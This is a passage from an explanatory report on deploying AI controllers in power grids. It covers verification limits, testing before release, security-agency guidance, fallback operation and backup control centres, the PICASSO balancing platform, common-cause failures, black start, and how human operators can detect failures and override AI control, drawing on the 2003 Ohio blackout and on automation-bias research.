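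Control rooms work with far larger grid models than Giraud and colleagues studied. The model for the Western Interconnection has about 20 times as many nodes as their largest grid. Their proofs also assume that no line opens, so they do not cover the N-1 rule. Chevalier and colleagues did test a neural network against the loss of each line, but the grid had four nodes and the network had four neurons. Computing time is a large part of the difficulty. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to calculate how much more than necessary a learned dispatch could cost in the worst case. Even in the simplified linear model, they could not finish any case on a 1,354-node grid within six hours.

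Some researchers doubt that such proofs are the right test for admitting an AI controller. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that they take a lot of computation and lead to overly pessimistic conclusions, because a neural network's worst case can be orders of magnitude worse than its average. An alternative is to certify each answer as the AI produces it. Chen and colleagues describe models that calculate a lower limit on the cost of the best possible solution for a given case. If the AI's dispatch costs €1.02 million and the lower limit is €1.00 million, the operator knows that the dispatch costs at most 2 percent more than the best possible one. This certificate covers only the cost of that one dispatch, so a shield still has to check its safety.

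### Testing before release

Operators can run an AI controller alongside the existing one without letting it act on the grid. Engineers then compare the decisions it makes from live data with what the operators did. Swissgrid similarly used its Autopilot as an advisory tool before letting it act on its own.

Parallel running exposes a controller to real data faults, but rare errors take a long time to appear. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If none of them is unsafe, operators can be 95 percent confident that the rate of unsafe decisions is below about 1 in 35,000, which could still mean about three a year. The calculation also assumes that later years resemble the test year, which may not include any system splits or major voltage disturbances.

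Parallel running also cannot reveal the effects of feedback. Because the AI's decisions are not carried out, they never affect the grid or the measurements the AI receives next. The test would therefore miss the growing swings that a delayed controller can cause. To find them, engineers have to connect the controller to a simulated grid that responds to its decisions, preferably through the real communication equipment with its delays.

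RAND proposes that regulators set up sandboxes where companies can test AI applications before using them on the grid. It also proposes that power companies report any use of AI in the electricity system. A shared sandbox could run several companies' controllers on one simulated grid to check for actions that are safe alone but harmful together, which a single company's test cannot do.

### What security agencies advise

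On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart, and the guidance covers power grids and other critical infrastructure.

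It tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they do choose AI, CISA recommends most of the barriers described above:

- safe operating bounds for equipment, and thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI;
- a way to bypass or replace the AI, and a return to conventional automation or manual control if it fails;
- tests on dedicated infrastructure first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production;
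- limits on active control by AI without a human in the loop.

The guidance's firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice would limit uses such as Swissgrid's Autopilot, which activates balancing energy without approval, though no Swiss agency helped write the guidance.

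CISA recommends that operators send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into it. This works well for forecasts and recommendations, but a closed-loop controller must be able to send commands back. CISA also recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, which would help investigators establish whether it had caused a blackout. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

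The guidance sets no numerical limits for a controller, such as how many megawatts it may move or how close to a line's limit it may go. Its worked example is predictive maintenance of a generator, where a mistake means replacing a part too early. CISA acknowledges that existing technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Grid operators who want closed-loop AI therefore have to set the limits themselves, which requires knowing their own grid well. For example, a 300 MW cap is small for Continental Europe as a whole, but after a system split, a change of that size could use up a small fragment's entire reserve.

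## What runs the grid when the AI controller is lost

If an AI controller fails or is switched off, other equipment has to keep the grid stable until people take over, which may take two or three hours. European operators have some experience of losing a central program. A conventional optimiser coordinates their balancing reserves every four seconds, and some countries have had to run without it.

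### From the first second to the third hour

Inertia, relays and droop control don't need commands from a central controller, so they keep working when it stops. If the controller crashes while the grid is stable, plants may stay at their last targets, and frequency hardly changes at first. Problems build up as demand moves away from the level those targets were set to meet.

Suppose one European operator loses its secondary controller and the shortage in its area then grows by 10 MW a minute. After an hour, droop control across the continent is covering 600 MW and frequency is 0.04 Hz below target. After three hours, it is covering 1,800 MW, or 60 percent of its reserve, and frequency is 0.12 Hz below target. The neighbours' secondary control does not help, because their area control errors stay at zero. If three operators had bought the same software and lost it together, their combined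 shortages would use up the whole droop reserve in 100 minutes.

| Time since the loss | What keeps the grid running | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 seconds | Inertia, relays, droop control | Local measurements and sound settings |
| Next 15 minutes | A conventional secondary controller in each area, or plants that hold their last targets | Working links to plants, and enough reserve within the area |
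| Up to two hours (North America) or three (EU) | Operators who balance by telephone, if they have to move to another control centre | Voice links, backup power and staff at the plants |
| After that | The backup control centre | Its own tools, data and power supply |

Engineers have to decide in advance what power plants do when no new targets arrive. Plants can safely hold their last target if the controller simply crashed, but not if it was already making errors before it stopped. If its final order wrongly cut output by 300 MW, the plants will keep producing 300 MW too little until somebody notices. A conventional controller that takes over at once would correct the mistake, if it has its own measurements and its own links to the plants.

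### Batteries and inverters that lose contact

Fleets of small devices also need a default behavior for when they lose their controller, and a poor choice can do more harm than the lost connection. Suppose 100,000 home batteries are each supplying 5 kW when their aggregator's server fails. If they all stop at once, the grid loses 500 MW in about a second. If they all keep supplying power and each holds 10 kWh, they will run out at about the same time, two hours later.

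A better default is for each battery to stop after a random delay of 5 to 30 minutes. The fleet's output then falls by about 20 MW a minute, which secondary control can replace. Meanwhile the batteries can still provide droop control, and those with grid-forming inverters can also support voltage.

How long a device waits before treating contact as lost also matters. With a limit of ten seconds, a short mobile network fault could send a whole fleet into its default mode. With a limit of an hour, the devices could keep following an outdated command through the evening peak. When the server returns, the aggregator has to stagger the new commands for the same reason it staggered the stop.

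When attackers cut the links to 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, the farms kept supplying power. Running on by default protected supply, but the distribution operators could not have turned the farms down remotely if a line had become overloaded. No default suits every situation, and one that a manufacturer installs in every device can make them all fail together, as Germany's 50.2 Hz setting nearly did.

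### The backup control centre

If the fault has disabled the control centre, its work has to move to a backup. In North America, NERC's standard EOP-008-2, which appears in WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, gives reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators at most two hours to get the backup fully working. Their plans must cover data and voice links, power supply, security and the tools that show the state of the grid. Once a year they must test the plan by timing the changeover and running the backup for at least two hours.

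The EU's emergency and restoration code, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), allows three hours for the move to a backup control room. Each TSO must have at least one such room in a different place, with all the critical tools and enough backup power for 24 hours. TSOs must rehearse the move every year and test their critical tools at least every three years. In the example of three operators with the same software, the droop reserve would run out within the three hours, so it matters that both sets of rules also require a procedure for running the grid during the move.

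To spare operators the cost of a third site, the American standard does not require a backup while either the main or the backup centre is out of service. WECC's text limits this exemption to two weeks for planned outages but sets no limit for unplanned ones. An operator that expects the outage to last more than six months has up to six months to submit a plan for ending it. Such an operator could therefore comply with the standard and have no backup for months.

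Software can also fail while the control centre stays open. Choi and colleagues report a 99.9 percent success rate for state estimation. At that rate, a control room that runs its estimator every minute would have about 526 failed runs a year, or nearly nine hours in total. An isolated failure does little harm because the previous estimate is only a minute old, but thirty in a row would leave operators and any AI controller with an estimate half an hour old.

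### PICASSO, one optimiser for many countries

PICASSO is the closest thing continental Europe has to a central controller. The platform has been running since June 2022 and lets transmission system operators share the automatic reserves used in secondary control. After Italy's operator reconnected in November 2025, the consultancy Sia Partners counted 20 connected operators. According to ENTSO-E, a single service provider runs the optimiser for all of them.

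ENTSO-E's *aFRR & IN Optimisation Mathematical Description for Publication* (2022) explains how the platform works. Every four seconds:

1. Each area's controller reports how much reserve the area needs.
2. The optimiser sets opposite needs against each other, so that one area's surplus covers another's shortage.
3. It selects the cheapest offers to cover the rest, within the capacity still free on the borders.
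4. It sends each area a correction in megawatts. All the corrections add up to zero.
5. Each area's own controller takes the correction into account and sends targets to its plants.

In one of ENTSO-E's examples, areas A and B each need 150 MW, but A has offers for only 100 MW and B for only 50 MW. C needs 50 MW and has offers for 100 MW, while D needs 100 MW and has offers for the same amount. On their own, A would be 50 MW short and B 100 MW short. The optimiser divides C's spare 50 MW between them in proportion to their shortages, so A gets 16.7 MW and B gets 33.3 MW. This reduces the total shortage from 150 MW to 100 MW.

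This is conventional mathematical optimisation and involves no machine learning. Under the published order of priority, the optimiser first meets as much of each area's need as it can, and then maximises the economic benefit. The TSOs chose not to let it raise output in one place and lower it in another just because the prices make this profitable. Their main concern is that such paired orders could create new imbalances while plants are still responding.

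An operator that disconnects from PICASSO loses the platform's corrections but keeps its own controller and offers. ENTSO-E (2023) writes that operators ensure acceptable frequency quality whether or not they are connected, and that in normal conditions they can do so without energy from other areas. The platform's main purpose is to use cheaper offers first. In Finland, the reserve market can continue locally while the national operator is disconnected, according to Fingrid's *PICASSO status*.

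Disconnecting can still cause a brief disturbance. Suppose area A is receiving 500 MW from area B when A's link fails. If A returns its correction to zero and replaces the 500 MW from its own plants, but B keeps sending power, the continent has 500 MW too much. Droop control would limit the rise in frequency to about 0.03 Hz. The two areas should therefore end the exchange at the same time.

The public record of failures is short. ENTSO-E (2023) reported that the optimiser had completed more than 11 million calculations since its launch, with 100 percent availability. But a single outage would stop many calculations in a row, so the 18 months they covered are a better measure of reliability than their number. Even a system that failed twice a year on average would have about a 5 percent chance of running that long without an outage.

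The links between operators have been less dependable. For all of 29 March 2026, the Finnish operator received no signal to help restore the Nordic grid's frequency. Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* attributes this to a failure in data exchange between TSOs. The notice does not say that PICASSO itself failed, and it reports unusually low use of the reserve but no loss of supply.

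Italy went without the platform for much longer. Its operator, Terna, left on 15 March 2024 at the national regulator's request (ENTSO-E, 2024) and returned more than 20 months later. Italy's grid ran on its own secondary control throughout, but the disconnection was planned, so Terna had two weeks to prepare.

Losing PICASSO therefore raises costs and cuts off some access to reserves, but each area can still balance itself. Wrong corrections would be more dangerous than none. If a fault made the platform send ten areas a correction that lowered output by 500 MW each, the continent would lose 5,000 MW, more than its droop reserve. The plants would need several minutes to respond, and an area could protect itself by capping the correction it accepts or by checking that all the corrections add up to zero. In 2022, ENTSO-E had PICASSO running on the same hardware, and with the same algorithm,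 as the separate platform for imbalance netting, so one fault could stop both.

### Why a second copy is a weak backup

An operator that depends on an AI controller might install two copies. Suppose that each fails once in every 1,000 occasions on which the grid needs it. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million occasions. But some failures have a shared cause, such as a bad update or a false measurement. If p is the probability that one copy fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

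probability that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5 percent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the shared causes account for almost all the risk.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both copies fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 occasions |
| 1% | 91,000 occasions |
| 5% | 20,000 occasions |
| 50% | 2,000 occasions |
| 100% | 1,000 occasions |

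A third copy would barely help. If the shared causes disable all three, the result at 5 percent is still about once in 20,000.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and it is probably far too low for wrong decisions. Two identical neural networks that receive the same data normally give the same answer, so if one is wrong, the other is too. The second copy protects against a broken server or a building fire, but hardly at all against a flaw in the model.

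Conventional software has the same problem. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled at 14:14, and the server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server automatically took over, but it also inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later, according to the joint US-Canadian investigation. Operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped while lines were disconnecting. The cascade that followed that afternoon cut off power to about 50 million people.

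NERC's current standard would not rule out a similar failure with AI. Under WECC's text, the main and backup functions must not depend on each other, but operators must also keep them consistent. Two control centres running identical AI models on separate servers could meet both requirements.

Buying the second controller from another vendor makes it less likely that both will fail from the same cause. The operator then pays for two products, and its engineers have to enter every change to the grid twice. The products may still share weaknesses if both vendors trained them on the same historical data or in the same simulator. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, an adversary trained against one team's agent also worked against another's. If the two controllers disagree, the operator needs a rule for which one to follow.

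A backup that uses a different method is a safer choice. A conventional controller cannot share a flaw in the neural network's training, although both may rely on the same data. It may run the grid less efficiently, but only while it is in charge. If AI saves an operator €25 million a year, each day on the conventional backup costs about €68,000 in lost savings. Keeping the backup up to date and its staff in practice would probably cost more.

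Operators can also divide control by region, so that each controller can harm only its own part of the grid. This works only if the regions use different software, or at least install updates at different times. Separate control also loses the benefit of pooling. In ENTSO-E's example with four areas, it raises the shortage from 100 to 150 MW, and in a second example, with five areas, from 300 to 500 MW. To avoid these larger shortages, each region would have to buy more reserve.

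A compromise is to share a system that can split into parts when necessary. Europe's joint intraday electricity market did this in January 2026, when an auction lacked the results of the Spanish operator's grid security analysis and the market partially decoupled automatically (SIDC, 2026). A shared AI controller could likewise let an area with missing data leave the common calculation, although real-time control allows much less time than an auction.

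### Dependence that grows unseen

Operators can prepare for the loss of a system only if they know they depend on it. On 23 February 2026, the Joint Allocation Office (JAO), which auctions capacity on Europe's cross-border lines, lost its main web domain. EURid, the registry for .eu addresses, had suspended it because of an administrative error (JAO, 2026). The suspension disrupted auctions, access to systems and communications, and JAO had to set up a second domain during the incident to restore part of the service. Real-time control was not affected, but the incident shows how an error at a minor external service can disable a shared one.

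Dependence on an AI controller can grow because the controller works well. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW, are the only connection between an exporting region and an importing one. Under the N-1 rule, they may carry 1,000 MW in total. An AI controller then proves able to shift 400 MW of generation from the exporting region to the importing one within the few minutes that a line can tolerate an overload. Operators let the lines carry 1,400 MW, and customers save money.

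Over the next few years, power stations in the importing region close because cheaper imports have replaced them. Then the AI fails on a winter evening. If one line now disconnects, the other has to carry 1,400 MW, and nothing will reduce the flow in time. To return the flow to 1,000 MW before a line disconnects, operators would need 400 MW of extra output in the importing region. The plants that could have supplied it have closed, so operators can only get back to a safe state by disconnecting customers.

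Each step in this story is reasonable, and the grid passes every N-1 check if operators assume that the AI works. Operators can fix this by treating the AI as an element that the grid must be able to lose. They would then limit the extra flow to what they could remove without the AI. If plants in the importing region can raise output by 20 MW a minute, and operators accept 15 minutes without N-1 protection, the extra flow should be at most 300 MW.

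Those plants also have to keep 300 MW free at all times. At €10 per megawatt per hour, this would cost about €26 million a year, which the operator should subtract from the savings it credits to the AI. If no savings are left, the AI was saving money only by using up the safety margin.

Operators need to rehearse running the grid without the AI, because having reserve on paper is not enough. NERC's two-hour test covers about 0.02 percent of a year and is meant to show that the backup centre works, not that the grid can run without its AI. A more demanding rehearsal would first lower flows to a level the fallback can handle, then switch the AI off for a full day in each season, including an evening peak. It would also reveal forgotten dependencies, such as a conventional controller that had come to rely on the AI's forecast.

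### Restarting a dead grid

If the fallback fails and the grid collapses, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid from power stations that can start without an outside supply. Most large stations cannot do this because their pumps, fans and controls run on power from the grid. A hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with a diesel generator can start alone, energise a line and supply a second station. Operators then connect customers in small blocks to give the generators a stable load. Once several separate parts of the grid are running, operators match their frequencies, voltages and phase angles and join them.

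Each step is delicate because a small island has little inertia. If an island has 2 GW-seconds of stored energy, connecting a 50 MW block of customers makes frequency fall at 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 2) = 0.63 Hz per second. A grid with 1,200 GW-seconds would have to lose 30 GW of generation for its frequency to fall as fast. Rooftop solar panels make this harder if they switch back on automatically when voltage returns, because operators cannot see or time the change.

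Restarting the grid depends heavily on communication. Under the EU code, the operators and plants involved need voice links with spare equipment and 24 hours of backup power. The European Commission also requires that a TSO's calls identify the caller and that the other side be able to answer at once. Neighbouring TSOs must tell each other which parts of their grids are live and how much power they can send across the border. Substations essential to the restart plan must also work for 24 hours without outside power, although regulators in Ireland and Latvia may approve a shorter time.

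In the Iberian blackout, the last customers got power back after around 17 hours, about 7 hours before the required 24 hours of backup power would have run out. A failed first attempt to restore the grid could use up that margin. When substation batteries run out, crews may have to operate switches by hand, and nobody can coordinate them once voice links fail. In GovAI's scenario of a week-long blackout, the required backup power would run out on the second day.

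Software has a smaller role in a black start than in normal operation. A state estimator may have too few working sensors for a reliable picture of the grid, and a neural network trained on an intact grid probably had no training data from one that is mostly dead. A controller in a distant data centre also needs power at both ends of the connection. The EU code requires 24 hours of backup for a TSO's critical tools, so a TSO that wants to use AI during restoration would need the data centre and its links to meet the same standard. Otherwise, its restoration plan has to work without the AI from the first step.

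## What human operators can override and how fast

Even if a grid can run without its AI, somebody has to decide when to switch the AI off. That person must notice the problem, understand it and act in time to fix it. Some disturbances leave an hour for this and others less than a second.

### How much time a person needs

Responding to a simple fault with an obvious remedy might take two minutes, assuming the measurement is 10 seconds old when the alarm appears and the operator takes 20 seconds to pick out the alarm, a minute to work out the cause and 30 seconds to choose and confirm a command. A real response can take much longer. For example, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that control-room staff at the Dutch operator TenneT direct switching by telephone.

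Operators who have not been controlling the process themselves need extra time to catch up. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on industrial control rooms, noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time to prepare.

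| Situation | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | A fraction of a second | Nothing |
| Britain loses 1 GW at its new minimum inertia | 3.3 seconds to 49.2 Hz if nothing responds | Nothing |
| Iberian cascade of 2025 | 24 seconds from the loss in Granada to the separation from France | At most, trigger one prepared action |
| A controller wrongly orders forty gas-fired plants down | 6 minutes until the droop reserve runs out | Stop the controller |
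| Ohio in 2003 | 60 minutes from the first major line failure to the uncontrollable cascade | Diagnose, consult and choose a remedy |
| Overload forecast for the next day | Hours | Compare several plans |

Engineers must set the response to the fastest disturbances in advance, through relay settings, load shedding and local battery response. Bainbridge argued that failures within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic, but this requires frequent training on a realistic simulator.

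When a disturbance takes minutes, an operator can let the controller act and stop it if it goes wrong. This works only if the controller cannot do too much damage before the operator reacts:

highest safe rate of change = largest tolerable error / time to notice, understand and stop

If operators need 12 minutes to stop the controller and are willing to lose 600 MW of droop reserve to a mistake, the controller must be limited to changing output by 50 MW a minute. Operators can't react in time to a battery fleet that can change its output by 600 MW in a second, so the fleet needs a cap on the total change instead. After operators stop the controller, the plants still have to return to their earlier output, which takes another four minutes for a 600 MW error if they can return at 150 MW a minute.

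Operators can approve decisions one by one if there are few of them and at least 15 minutes to act. An operator who spent two minutes on each decision could check 30 an hour. PICASSO, the European platform for balancing energy, calculates new corrections every four seconds, or 900 times an hour. No control room could approve every correction, even though the plants that carry them out take minutes to respond.

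### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada began slowly enough for operators to intervene. They had the authority to do so, but for most of the time they did not know that they needed to. The account in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives these times for the Ohio utility FirstEnergy:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reached the control room |
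| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a shared line that had briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy had no record of it |
| 15:05 | A first 345 kV line touched a tree and disconnected, at 44 percent of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second line did the same, at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | A third did the same, at 93 percent of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating |
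| 15:45 | The shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth 345 kV line disconnected under overload, and the cascade became uncontrollable |

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled without warning because the system lacked a function to raise an alarm when the program failed. The rest of the energy management system was still collecting mostly correct data and could send commands, but operators relied on alarms to know where to look. Two servers automatically paged the computer staff when they failed. The staff restarted one at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room that alarms were working again.

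Outsiders gave FirstEnergy's operators plenty of clues. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the shared line had disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. AEP then dismissed its own recording as a "fluke". A nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage swings. FirstEnergy's operators rarely passed these clues on to each other. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator handling voltage sat across the hall from those handling the lines.

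The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided an independent check, but its state estimator was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix an error, forgotten to switch them back on and gone to lunch. When MISO's staff noticed this, the program still could not find a solution because its model listed a disconnected line as in service.

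After the first line failed, FirstEnergy no longer met the N-1 rule and had 30 minutes to return to a safe state. The remedy was to disconnect customers around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force's simulations indicate that disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW of load before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line in service. Just before 16:05:57, the cut needed would have been 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the area's peak load that year. Elsewhere, however, the Task Force writes that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late. The operators therefore had between 4 and 24 minutes left when one of them first reported that the computers were failing.

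The rules allowed operators to disconnect customers, but even a fully informed operator might not have done it quickly enough. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its emergency plan relied largely on crews travelling to switches. It also had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it. FirstEnergy's operators showed this bias when they took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy and discounted the people who told them otherwise. Operators could make the same mistake when an AI controller raises no warning.

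Bainbridge had described the problem twenty years earlier. She wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

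Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. An operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also warned that a controller can mask a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. The frozen reading at TenneT Germany in 2019 had a similar effect, because the controller kept the area control error at zero while the real shortage grew.

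Her other main concern was that operators would lose their skill. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it, and their timing gets worse when they stop. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, whereas one who is out of practice may overshoot and make the process oscillate. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal operation. Only the first generation of operators after automation can draw on what they learned before it. At Swissgrid, for instance, operators chose balancing energy by hand until 2025, so a recruit who joins now may never have done it under pressure.

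Bainbridge made these points by argument, citing some supporting studies, mostly from process plants and aviation. They have held up well. In a later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that have since led to accidents.

Experiments on automation bias have had more mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing their own kind of work, which included all four that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

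Grid operators do have that incentive, so the results from online workers probably overstate the danger for them. But a short experiment cannot reproduce years of reliable service. If an AI adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator receives 20 per shift, the operator will see an error about once in 50 shifts. Checking the other 999 recommendations will feel like wasted effort. The operators in Ohio were experts doing their own job, and they still trusted their screens over what callers told them.

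### What TenneT's operators did with an AI adviser

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions, TenneT's tool for relieving overloaded lines, with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded lines in the next day's forecast and opening the drawing that shows which switches to change. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two asked for help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100.

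Trust was lower, at 69 out of 100. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help them in their work. Three of the eight also did some freer exercises. They rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and reported practically no workload. The researchers had chosen two of these three for doing especially well in the first round, so the ratings may be too favorable.

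The study shows that operators can use GridOptions, but it provides little evidence on whether they would catch its mistakes, because none of the tasks contained a poor recommendation. The researchers suggest testing this next and note that results might differ in a stressful situation. They expect that offering operators several plans instead of one will reduce blind acceptance. This is plausible, since operators must look at the plans to choose among them, but the study had no comparison group.

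A better test would give some operators correct advice and others occasionally wrong advice, and measure how often and how quickly they noticed the errors. The European research project AI4REALNET has developed some of the tools for such a test. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project defined 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, along with programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. Its protocols cover operators' workload and trust.

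### What a usable override needs

The switch that disconnects an AI controller should stop its commands but leave the operators' measurements and displays running. In 2003, FirstEnergy could fix its stalled alarms only by restarting its entire energy management system. Staff discussed a restart after 15:42 but decided against it, because the grid was already in danger and a restart would have left them with even fewer functions. Operators would face the same dilemma if a utility's AI and control-room software could not run without each other.

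Pressing the switch should hand control to a conventional controller that has been tracking plant output, so that the change does not jolt the grid. The operator also needs to see what the AI had started. Suppose the AI has ordered 600 MW of extra output over 20 minutes, and 200 MW has arrived when the operator disconnects it. Somebody has to decide whether to cancel the other 400 MW. The AI may have ordered it to cover a real evening peak, so cancelling it automatically could cause the shortage the operator wanted to avoid.

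A failed controller also has to be easy to recognise. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than gradually get worse. One simple method is to send a test alarm through the normal software every minute and have separate equipment sound a buzzer if two in a row fail to arrive. In Ohio in 2003, this would have warned operators more than an hour and a half before the cascade. NERC, the North American standards body, found that the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the fault on their own (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004).

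Developers also try to help operators judge the AI by displaying its reasons and its confidence:

- The adviser in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) shows the projected effect of each option before the operator confirms one.
- AINETUS, an open-source grid assistant, adds explanations and estimates of uncertainty to its recommendations, LF Energy writes.
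- In a simulated chemical plant, the AI panel in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) gives the root cause of a predicted failure even before the alarm.

A projected power flow is the most useful of these because an operator can compare it with an independent calculation. A confidence score is harder to check, and a model can be confident and wrong. Bainbridge set a stricter standard, that if an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a pace the operator can follow, even if a different method would work better. A large neural network would rarely meet this standard, which is a reason to rely on limits and independent checks instead of expecting operators to follow its reasoning.

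Somebody on every shift also needs clear authority to disconnect the AI without asking a manager. A needless disconnection costs only a few hours of the AI's savings, so operators can reasonably act on suspicion. But if the grid no longer holds enough reserve to run without the AI, they will rightly hesitate.

Operators' authority to override an AI controller is of little use if they haven't practised using it. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Drills for operators who supervise an AI controller should include unexpected silent failures and wrong advice. No simulator can cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short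 time in every shift. Grid operators could do this with redispatch or the purchase of balancing energy, but not with actions that must happen within seconds.

### Approval or speed

Rule-makers mostly want humans to make the final decision. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations advises that the operator should have the final input. The EU's AI Act treats AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, has postponed it to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether software that only selects balancing energy would count as a safety component.

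The argument against requiring human approval is that it wastes time when time is short. Utility Dive reports that researchers and vendors expect AI to make grid management fully autonomous in real time. ERCOT claims only that machine-learning recommendations help its operators decide faster in critical moments. The adviser in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* produces recommendations in less than three seconds. If the operator then takes two minutes to approve one, approval accounts for about 98 percent of the delay, and a faster algorithm would hardly help. The adviser can still save a lot of time if the operator would otherwise have to simulate each option by hand.

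The Ohio blackout gives some support to both sides. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM, its regional coordinator, to cut 350 MW of power trades to relieve an overloaded line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators tried to confirm why AEP needed so much. The line failed at 15:41 while they were still discussing this. Such cuts normally took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, so this one would have come far too late even without the discussion. But a system that approved the request instantly would not have helped much. The Task Force later calculated that the cut would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was not part of those trades.

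Acting without waiting for human approval is therefore easiest to justify when the right action is already known. A relay that sheds load when voltage falls below a set level needs no approval in the moment, because engineers approved the rule beforehand. Such a relay might have protected Ohio's grid without any AI, even though the operators didn't understand what was happening. Human approval is most useful in unfamiliar situations that leave time to think, when a person can phone a neighbouring grid operator, question a reading or notice that the proposed remedy addresses the wrong problem.

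If "final input" means approving every action, NERC's advice can't work for fast control and would limit AI to slower tasks. If it also covers setting limits in advance and stopping the controller, operators can follow it however fast the controller acts. But advance approval can go out of date. Argentina's protection scheme acted as its engineers had approved, but the grid had changed since then. Someone has to review each pre-approved action whenever a line, a plant or the AI model changes, and withdraw it if it is no longer suitable.
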